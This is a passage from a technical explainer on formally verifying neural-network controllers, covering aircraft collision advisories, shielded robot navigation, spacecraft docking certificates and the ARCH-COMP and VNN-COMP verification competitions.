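| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 1.39 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 0.53 | 7,846 |

Mapping every region can take far longer than determining whether a network is safe. In the third row, a counterexample appeared within three minutes, but the full list of regions took five and a half hours. The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how finely the network's linear pieces divide the space, so the network in the third row may not be nine times as dangerous as the one in the fifth.

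The team found a concrete near-collision for each of the six unsafe cases. In one, the pilot has followed an instruction to climb when the network's instruction changes to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

"Safe" in the first two rows has a narrow meaning. Teuber and colleagues followed the proof they built on and left out all moments when the network reports "clear of conflict", so the result does not show that the network always warns the pilot in time. It also assumes that the intruder flies level. When the intruder could climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two advisories as well. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact test in Mosaic's last step because the straight-line approximation alone gave false alarms.

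A third controller steered a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. Mosaic then took 4.1 hours to show that the controller's actions were potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space, and confirmed counterexamples in 72 regions. The failures need particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the tests almost never produced. Z3 had only four seconds per region, so some of the other potentially unsafe regions may be harmless.

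### Choosing among trained robots

When a controller fails, an engineer can also train several more and use a verifier to choose among them. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to robots in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. Training runs that start from different random weights can produce controllers that earn about the same reward but have different faults, as the copies of Aurora did, and a verifier can tell these controllers apart.

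The method needs at least one candidate that passes. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 controllers for each of two tasks, changing only the random seed. In Particle World, a point moves across a plane to a target while avoiding obstacles. In Mapless Navigation, a robot crosses an unknown arena using only its own sensors. The average success rate was over 90 per cent in both tasks. The five best controllers for each task had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet for each of them the verifier found inputs on which it could hit something. None of the hundreds of controllers was safe on the whole input range.

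A hundred trials can easily miss a rare fault. The team later ran the five Particle World controllers without protection and recorded collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If these rates are per trip, a controller with a rate of 0.33 per cent has a 72 per cent chance of completing 100 trips without a crash.

Selection may therefore work for a rule that covers a limited set of states, where some candidates pass, but may fail for a rule that covers every possible input. Corsi and colleagues concluded that selection fails in the second case and added a shield.

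### Running the shield only where it is needed

Like the shield of Zhu and colleagues, this one replaces unsafe actions. Software generates it from rules such as "never collide", which the user writes in a temporal logic. The user must also supply a model of how the robot moves.

In Particle World the shield prevented every collision, but running it at every step made an episode take 31 to 40 times as long. The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, so Corsi and colleagues mapped the states in which the controller is provably safe and switched the shield off there.

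The mapping began with ε-ProVe, an algorithm from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). It tests random points in a box of inputs and labels the box safe if it finds no violation. Otherwise it labels the box unsafe or cuts it into smaller boxes and repeats the test on each.

The number of points determines the strength of the guarantee. Suppose that more than a share 1 − R of a box is unsafe. Then n random points all miss the unsafe part with a probability below Rⁿ. To be right about m boxes at once with probability α, the algorithm needs

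n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m))

For R = 0.99 and α = 0.95, a single box needs 299 points, and 60,000 boxes need 1,391 points each. The number per box grows slowly, which makes the method practical for large maps. But the guarantee is only that, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of each "safe" box is unsafe. That 1 per cent is a share of the box's volume, so a robot that often passes through the unsafe part could encounter it much more than 1 per cent of the time.

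Corsi and colleagues removed this uncertainty by running Marabou on every box that ε-ProVe had labelled safe. If Marabou found a counterexample, they relabelled the box unsafe. Both tools run only once, before the robot starts. For each Particle World controller, ε-ProVe took four to eight minutes and Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours, on a cluster with 160 processors.

In Particle World, the map contained about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, and searching them at every step would use up much of the time saved. A clustering algorithm therefore merges neighbouring boxes into fewer, larger ones. The larger boxes include some safe states, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, but no unsafe state is left out. The team also tried compressing the map further into a logical formula, but looking up states in the formula was slightly slower than using the boxes, so they left that step out of the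 timings.

| Task | Running time with full shield | Running time with guided shield | Share of steps with shield on | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29 to 45% | 41 to 65% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1 to 62% | 21 to 67% |

Running times are relative to the same controller without a shield. The paper reports a saving of 71 per cent for one navigation controller, but the running times it lists, 4.5 and 1.6, work out to a saving of 64 per cent.

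The savings in the second row come with a weaker guarantee. To speed up the experiment, Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check for Mapless Navigation, so the shield was off in boxes that sampling alone had labelled safe. Some of those boxes may contain unsafe states.

Checking the map also takes time. One navigation controller used the shield on only 1.3 per cent of its steps but still took 1.6 times as long as it did without a shield. The shield can account for only about a twelfth of the extra time, so most of it probably went into checking whether the current state lay in an unsafe box. The team encoded 1,000 rules in each shield and says that this number does not affect the relative time saving. That seems doubtful, because a shield with fewer rules would run faster while the lookup would take as long as before, so the saving would shrink.

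In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues instead use the map to restrict where an aquatic drone may operate while it monitors water quality. They find unsafe regions by sampling and exclude them from the permitted area. A barrier function then corrects any action that would take the drone out of that area or into an obstacle. In a realistic simulator, an ordinary PPO controller collided in 11 per cent of runs and reached its goal in 84 per cent. With the correction, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 87 per cent. The 3-point gain in successful runs is well within the reported spread of about 10 points, but the 11-point fall in collisions is much larger than the spread for collisions, about 3 points. The collision result comes only from simulation, and the map's guarantee is only probabilistic.

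### Bounding the map from both sides

A map can also leave some areas undecided while every label on it is exact. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) computes an inner region, which lies entirely within the preimage, and an outer region, which contains all of it. Only the space between them is undecided.

The regions come from linear functions that lie below and above the network's output. For the braking network between 0 and 3 m, standard bounds are

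2 + d/3 ≤ N(d) ≤ 2 + d

The lower bound reaches 3 only at 3 m, so at first the inner region for "a force of at least 3" is that single point. The upper bound reaches 3 at 1 m, so the outer region runs from 1 to 3 m. Suppose the range is then cut at 1.5 m. On the left half, the network is linear and the bounds match it exactly, which adds the distances from 1 to 1.5 m to the inner region. On the right half, the new lower bound is 4 − d/3, which is at least 3 throughout. The inner and outer regions now both run from 1 to 3 m, so the map is exact after one cut. A network with more inputs and neurons would need many more cuts.

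Computing an exact preimage is intractable in general, so the most recent work uses approximate maps as a guide and leaves the proof to a verifier. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains a neural network as a safety certificate, a function whose values mark the states from which a system can stay safe. The certificate is valid only if no state violates certain conditions. Enumeration finds regions where the conditions fail, and training concentrates on those regions. A formal verifier checks the finished certificate, so a mistake in the approximate map can slow training but doesn't affect the final guarantee.

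Even with these refinements, computing preimages backwards from a network's outputs can waste computation on inputs that the system never receives. Teuber and colleagues point out that their search is efficient because an invariant limits it in advance to the relevant states, an advantage that a backward computation alone would lose.

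## Spacecraft docking and tool competitions: how far verification scales

Verifiers ran out of time on ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units and on wireless controllers with fewer than 100. Verification time depends on the number of inputs, the number of decisions and the tightness of the bounds, as well as the number of units. A spacecraft controller with just 40 units shows how these factors combine.

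### Where the time goes

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a claimed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but every known method for finding counterexamples or ruling them out can take time that grows exponentially with the number of units.

A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and m clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements is true, such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, and let the output be the sum of these terms:

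- for each clause: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))
- for each variable: ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2a)

No term can exceed 1. A clause's term reaches 1 only if its three statements add up to at least 1, and a variable's term reaches 1 only if the variable is exactly 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach n + m only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that decides whether the output is always below n + m also decides whether the puzzle has a solution. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network needs only 600 units. Computer scientists have looked for a fast general method for such puzzles for more than fifty years without finding one, so a verifier that is fast on every network is unlikely.

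This result concerns the worst case, and networks with few inputs are often much easier to verify. In a network with four inputs and 20 units per layer, the first layer has about a million conceivable combinations of phases, but it can divide the input space into at most 6,196 regions. With 20 inputs, all million combinations could occur. Extra inputs also increase the number of boxes needed to cover the input range. Halving the range of each of twelve inputs gives 4,096 boxes, and the APL team's finer grid had 23.2 million cubes for only three variables.

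Verifying k decisions in a row is harder still, because it requires either k copies of the network in one query or bounds whose errors build up from one decision to the next. A breakpoint search then multiplies the computation by the number of verifier calls, which was 16 or 9,901 in the earlier example with one open number.

### A controller that has to dock

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, study a controller that steers one spacecraft towards another. Its four inputs are the craft's position and velocity in a plane, relative to the target. Its two outputs are thrusts of up to 1 newton, and the craft has a mass of 12 kg. To dock, it has to reach a square 0.7 m wide around the target. On the way it must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

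speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. At 10 m, the limit is about 0.22 m/s.

The team trained networks of several sizes and simulated 4,000 trips with each. The networks learned to dock more easily than they learned to obey the limit. One with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but kept to the limit on only 5 per cent of trips. One with two layers of 64 docked and kept to the limit on every trip, while one with two layers of 200 broke the limit on 8 per cent of trips. For verification, the team chose two layers of 20, close to the smallest size that could learn the task in a reasonable time.

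All of the simulated networks took at least 50 steps on average to dock. Unrolling the chosen network over 50 steps would require 50 copies of it, with 2,000 ReLU units in total, and Mandal and colleagues judged that even the best verifiers were unlikely to prove docking this way.

The speed limit causes another problem, because speed and distance both involve square roots and the verifier accepts only linear conditions. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, a companion paper by the same team, instead estimates a vector's length by taking its largest extent over 400 evenly spaced directions. This estimate never exceeds the true length and falls short by at most 0.003 per cent. It uses only linear formulas and maximums, which a ReLU verifier can handle.

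### Three attempts that gave no guarantee

Reachability analysis computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. If no set touches an unsafe state and one of them lies entirely inside the goal, the system is safe and reaches the goal. Mandal and colleagues tried three versions on the docking task, and all three failed:

- **Forward tubes** start from the initial states and build a set that contains everything reachable in the next k steps, then repeat. The team could not find a sequence of sets that ended inside the docking square.
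- **Backward tubes** start from the docking square and look for states that are certain to enter it within k steps, then repeat. The difficulty was computing large enough sets at each stage.
- **Grid reachability** divides the states into cells and draws an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first can lead to the second. Docking is certain if the arrows form no loops and never leave the grid. The team found loops however finely they cut the cells, and every cell had a path out of the grid.

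A path through the grid may be one that no craft can follow, because each arrow only has to be possible from some state in its cell. One path, for example, moves towards the target for three cells and then enters a cell where the craft is moving away. Trainify's graphs of boxes produce false counterexamples for the same reason.

Such over-estimates can grow quickly. For the toy car, interval arithmetic roughly triples the width of the range of possible gaps at each decision, so after 40 decisions the range would be about 10¹⁹ times too wide.

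### What k-induction proved

The team had more success with k-induction. The craft sometimes moves away from the target before it turns round, so they could not use distance as a quantity that always falls, as they had wanted. Instead they proved a weaker rule, that within some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed falls by at least a fixed amount. They measured both as sums of absolute values, such as |x| + |y| for the distance, to keep the formulas piecewise linear. Speed cannot drop below zero, so it cannot fall forever, and the distance must eventually fall.

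The check covered positions up to 25 m from the target along each axis and speeds up to 0.2 m/s in each direction. The team began with 25 regions and split any region on which the verifier timed out, ending with 71. Marabou proved the rule in all of them, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The regions near the target were the hardest. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes.

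The proof shows only that the craft starts to approach at some point, not that it docks. Mandal and colleagues leave the proof that it keeps approaching to future work. The argument also needs the rule to hold in every state the craft visits. A craft at the edge of the checked region and moving outwards will leave the region, and the proof does not cover what happens outside it.

Even this result required a new controller. The original had two layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k the team tried. In one counterexample, the craft started about 0.7 m from the target and moved steadily away for many steps before turning back. The team then cut the layers to 20 neurons, removed two inputs that were nonlinear functions of the others, and changed the reward to encourage direct approaches.

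### One step instead of fifty

A certificate avoids unrolling altogether. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state, and a neural Lyapunov barrier certificate is one computed by a neural network. Mandal and colleagues require three conditions, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β for every starting state x
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, where x′ is the next state
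- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x

V starts at or below β and falls at every step, so it never reaches α and the craft never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lowest value, so it cannot fall forever, and the craft must reach the goal. Zhu and colleagues only required that their shield's barrier not rise, which proves safety but doesn't prove that the system reaches its goal.

The second condition involves only one decision. Its query contains one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for x and one for x′. The certificate has two layers of 30 neurons, so the query has 160 ReLU units in total, compared with 2,000 for 50 unrolled steps. The query stays the same size however long the trip takes.

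In the toy car example, the starting gap is between 1.5 and 9 m, the goal is a gap between 2.5 and 3.5 m, and any gap below 1.5 m is unsafe. The candidate function V(d) = |d − 3| is at most 6 at the start, so β can be 6. At any gap from 1.5 to 9 m outside the goal, the next decision lowers V by at least 0.5. From 9 m, for instance, the gap shrinks to 6 m and V falls from 6 to 3. But the last condition fails, because V would have to be above 6 at a gap of zero and is only 3.

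For the spacecraft, the team trained the controller and its certificate together until they satisfied the certificate's conditions at every sampled state. The team then used Marabou to search for states that violated the conditions, added points near each counterexample to the training data, and resumed training. The final proof therefore applies to a controller that was trained to fit its certificate. An engineer who must verify an existing controller without changing it could train only the certificate, but there might not be one that fits.

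The proof of arrival also gives no useful time limit. In the experiments, β was 1 and ε was 10⁻⁷, so if V can fall as low as −10, the conditions allow 110 million steps before docking. Simulated trips were far shorter, but the certificate does not guarantee short trips.

### Filtering and composition

We can easily repair the toy car's failed certificate by setting V to 7 whenever the gap is below 1.5 m. The last condition then holds with α = 7, and the second condition no longer applies to those gaps. In this method, which Mandal and colleagues call filtering, simple tests identify the unsafe states and the goal, and the certificate returns a fixed value for each. The network only has to learn values for the remaining states, and the verifier has fewer conditions to check.

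The team compared certificates with and without filtering on five starting squares, from 2 to 10 m wide. They ran each method five times per square, with a 12-hour limit per run. Without filtering, only one of the 25 runs succeeded, on the smallest square. With filtering, all five runs succeeded on the 4 m square, in just under two hours on average, and two of five succeeded on the 6 m square. Neither method succeeded on the two largest squares. The unfiltered version was the team's own implementation of an earlier method, so another implementation might do better.

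Composition extends the range by linking several controllers. The first brings the craft to the docking square from nearby. Each later one starts further out and only has to reach the states covered by the previous controller's certificate. At run time, a simple program chooses the controller for the current state and switches when the craft reaches the next controller's region.

The largest result used five controllers. The times below come from subtracting the successive totals in the paper:

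| Stage | Width of starting square | Fastest successful run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m | 61 minutes | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 10 m | 48 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 14 m | 44 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 18 m | 63 minutes | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 22 m | 129 minutes | 5 of 5 |

The total is 5.7 hours if we count the fastest run at every stage, or 9.1 hours if we count the slowest run at the last stage instead. Both figures leave out the other runs, including the three that failed at stage 1, so the total computing time was several times higher. The time per stage grew slowly while the area covered grew more than thirteenfold.

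Each stage remains tractable to verify because its goal depends on only one earlier certificate. A goal that included the regions of all the earlier certificates would be larger and easier to reach, but each stage would then add another network to the query. The team rejected that option because it would require too much computation.

In the original task the craft started 150 m away, and the 22 m square still covers less than 1 per cent of the area within that distance.

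### Twelve control tasks, two still open

An annual competition called ARCH-COMP shows how closed-loop tools perform on controllers that they cannot retrain. Four tools took part in the latest edition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. At least one tool settled ten of the twelve tasks, by a proof or a counterexample. The table gives some of the results:

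| Task | Neurons in hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | proven, 3 s | proven, 3 s | proven, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | proven, 33 s | proven, 58 min | undecided |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | proven, 412 s | proven, 135 s | undecided |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | proven, 2 s | proven, 22 s | proven, 8 s |
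| Docking | 2 × 256 | undecided | – | undecided |

These tools use reachability analysis. Unlike plain intervals, CORA's sets and the other two tools' polynomials track how variables depend on one another, which slows the growth of errors. When the sets still grow too fast, the tools split the starting region. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 boxes.

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as trained with reinforcement learning. Many of the others learned to imitate an existing controller.

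The two open tasks are docking and cart-pole. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the rule runs to 10 seconds, so it spans 500 decisions. CORA proved the rule only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original starting region.

The docking task covers 40 decisions and starts much further out than in the certificate study, at 70 to 106 m along each axis. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting region also leaves very little room for error. At the corner nearest the target, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the craft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s. An over-estimate of 2 per cent is enough to make the proof fail, and CORA's sets grew far more than that. JuliaReach proved the rule after halving the range of starting speeds, which lowers the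 top starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

Tools can also disagree because they model different systems. Three tools proved the rule for a single pendulum, while the fourth, immrax, falsified it. Immrax models a controller that reacts continuously, while the others model one that acts every 0.05 seconds. For a task about the orientation of a rigid body, the table of immrax's results says "falsified" but the accompanying text reports a proof, so one of them must be wrong. The tools also checked a simplified version of the aircraft advisory task. They considered only one acceleration at each step, although the rule covers every acceleration a pilot might choose.

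Progress from one year to the next has been modest. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same twelve tasks, and CORA failed on docking then too. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the returning tools' verdicts hardly changed in 2026. The main gain was speed, after JuliaReach's developers rewrote some of its libraries. JuliaReach's proof for a double pendulum, for example, went from 40 minutes to 14.

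### Larger networks, single decisions

Another competition, VNN-COMP, tests open-loop verification, and its networks are much larger. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of queries. These six show the range of sizes:

| Queries about | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 |
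| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |

The docking controller with two layers of 20 neurons has 562 parameters. The size of the largest networks does not show that verifiers could handle an equally large controller in a closed loop. Each query about the image classifier covers one decision, and some of these queries allow only one pixel to change. The lattice networks have only two inputs, which limits how many combinations of phases can occur.

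NN4Sys is the set closest to Aurora and Pensieve. Six of its twelve networks choose video bitrates, four estimate how many records a database query will return, and two predict where a record is stored. Some rules limit the prediction error, while others require monotonicity, as diffRL's do. Its developers, who include the team behind the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, adapted the networks to suit the competition. The original system for finding records uses a tree of small networks. Verifiers could not easily handle the switch from one network to another, so the developers trained a single larger network instead, and a proof about that network does not carry over to the original system.

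The time limits for all the queries in a set can total at most six hours, which allows 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. That is short compared with the four hours Reluplex once took on a single ACAS Xu query, although today's tools also run on faster hardware. Seven tools finished the competition, with alpha-beta-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second.

A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that breaks the rule. But if every tool wrongly reported a proof, all of them would earn points. One set of queries, SoundnessBench, therefore tests the verifiers for this error.

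Entrants also mean different things by "proven". SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. For large networks, NNV can switch to a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer who needs a proof has to check which method produced the verdict.

The organisers scheduled the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon, as Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

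### Controllers trained for easy proofs

The two navigation controllers in ARCH-COMP show how strongly the training method can affect the computation a proof needs. Both have two layers of 64 neurons and must steer a robot round an obstacle to a goal. One learned from individual states in the usual way, while the other learned from sets of states, so that each change to its weights took account of every state in a set.

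CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller but only 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller. Both controllers use networks of the same size, so size cannot explain these differences. Sasaki and colleagues do not compare the controllers' rewards, so it is unclear how much reward, if any, the robust one loses.

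The docking team changed the network and the task as well as the training method. They removed most of the network's neurons and two of its inputs, and started training trips only 5 m from the target instead of 150 m. Smaller networks were not always worse in simulation, but the shorter starting distance makes the task much easier.

Engineers can also make the model of the controlled system easier to verify. The quadrotor queries in VNN-COMP replace the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The whole control loop then consists of ReLU units, which the verifiers handle well. But the proof of stability covers only the approximate model, and applying it to the real equations also requires a bound on the approximation error.

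### How much rounding a proof can absorb

Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding, and these fooled every verifier they tested. The rules of VNN-COMP deal with part of this problem. Some tools reported counterexamples whose outputs differed from those computed by onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks, though Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether rounding was the cause. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and ran every counterexample through onnxruntime, counting a violation only if it also occurred there.

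A proof can't be tested as simply, because it covers infinitely many inputs. PyRAT, one of the entrants, accounts for rounding when it computes its bounds, according to its developers. To cover a deployed controller, such bounds must also allow for the order in which the controller's hardware adds numbers.

The docking certificates guarantee that V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ per step, which leaves little margin for rounding error. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, neighbouring numbers close to 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. A rounding difference in the thrust slightly changes the next state, and that could cancel the guaranteed fall in V. Training used a target fall of 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, so the real margin may be larger almost everywhere, but the proof does not guarantee it.

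A breakpoint search could measure this margin. Raising ε only tightens the second condition, so a template with ε left open is nested. Its breakpoint is the largest decrease in V guaranteed at every step. An engineer could compare this decrease with the largest change in V that rounding can cause, and train further if the margin is too small.

### Limits that no tool can remove

Better software may well settle the open tasks in ARCH-COMP. Simulations suggest that the docking controller obeys its speed limit, and tighter sets might be enough to prove it. Existing tools also have gaps that engineering work could fix. For example, CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for a system that switches between several networks, so their developers had to write special programs for the aircraft task.

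Because the verification problem is NP-complete, every complete verifier will be slow on some networks, however well it is written, unless someone finds a fast algorithm for all NP-complete problems. Useful controllers need not be among the slow cases, and the navigation results suggest that training can steer away from them. Rules about runs of unlimited length are harder still to verify. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every system, so a failed search for a certificate leaves open whether the controller is safe.

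The airplane task in ARCH-COMP counts as settled because three tools found a flight that breaks its rule. No tool can prove a rule that the controller breaks, so a proof would require a different controller or a weaker rule.

A closed-loop proof, like a shield's guarantee, is only as reliable as its model of the physics. The docking studies use a linear approximation of the relative motion of two orbiting spacecraft and assume perfect knowledge of position and velocity. Engineers have to measure how closely a real spacecraft follows those equations.
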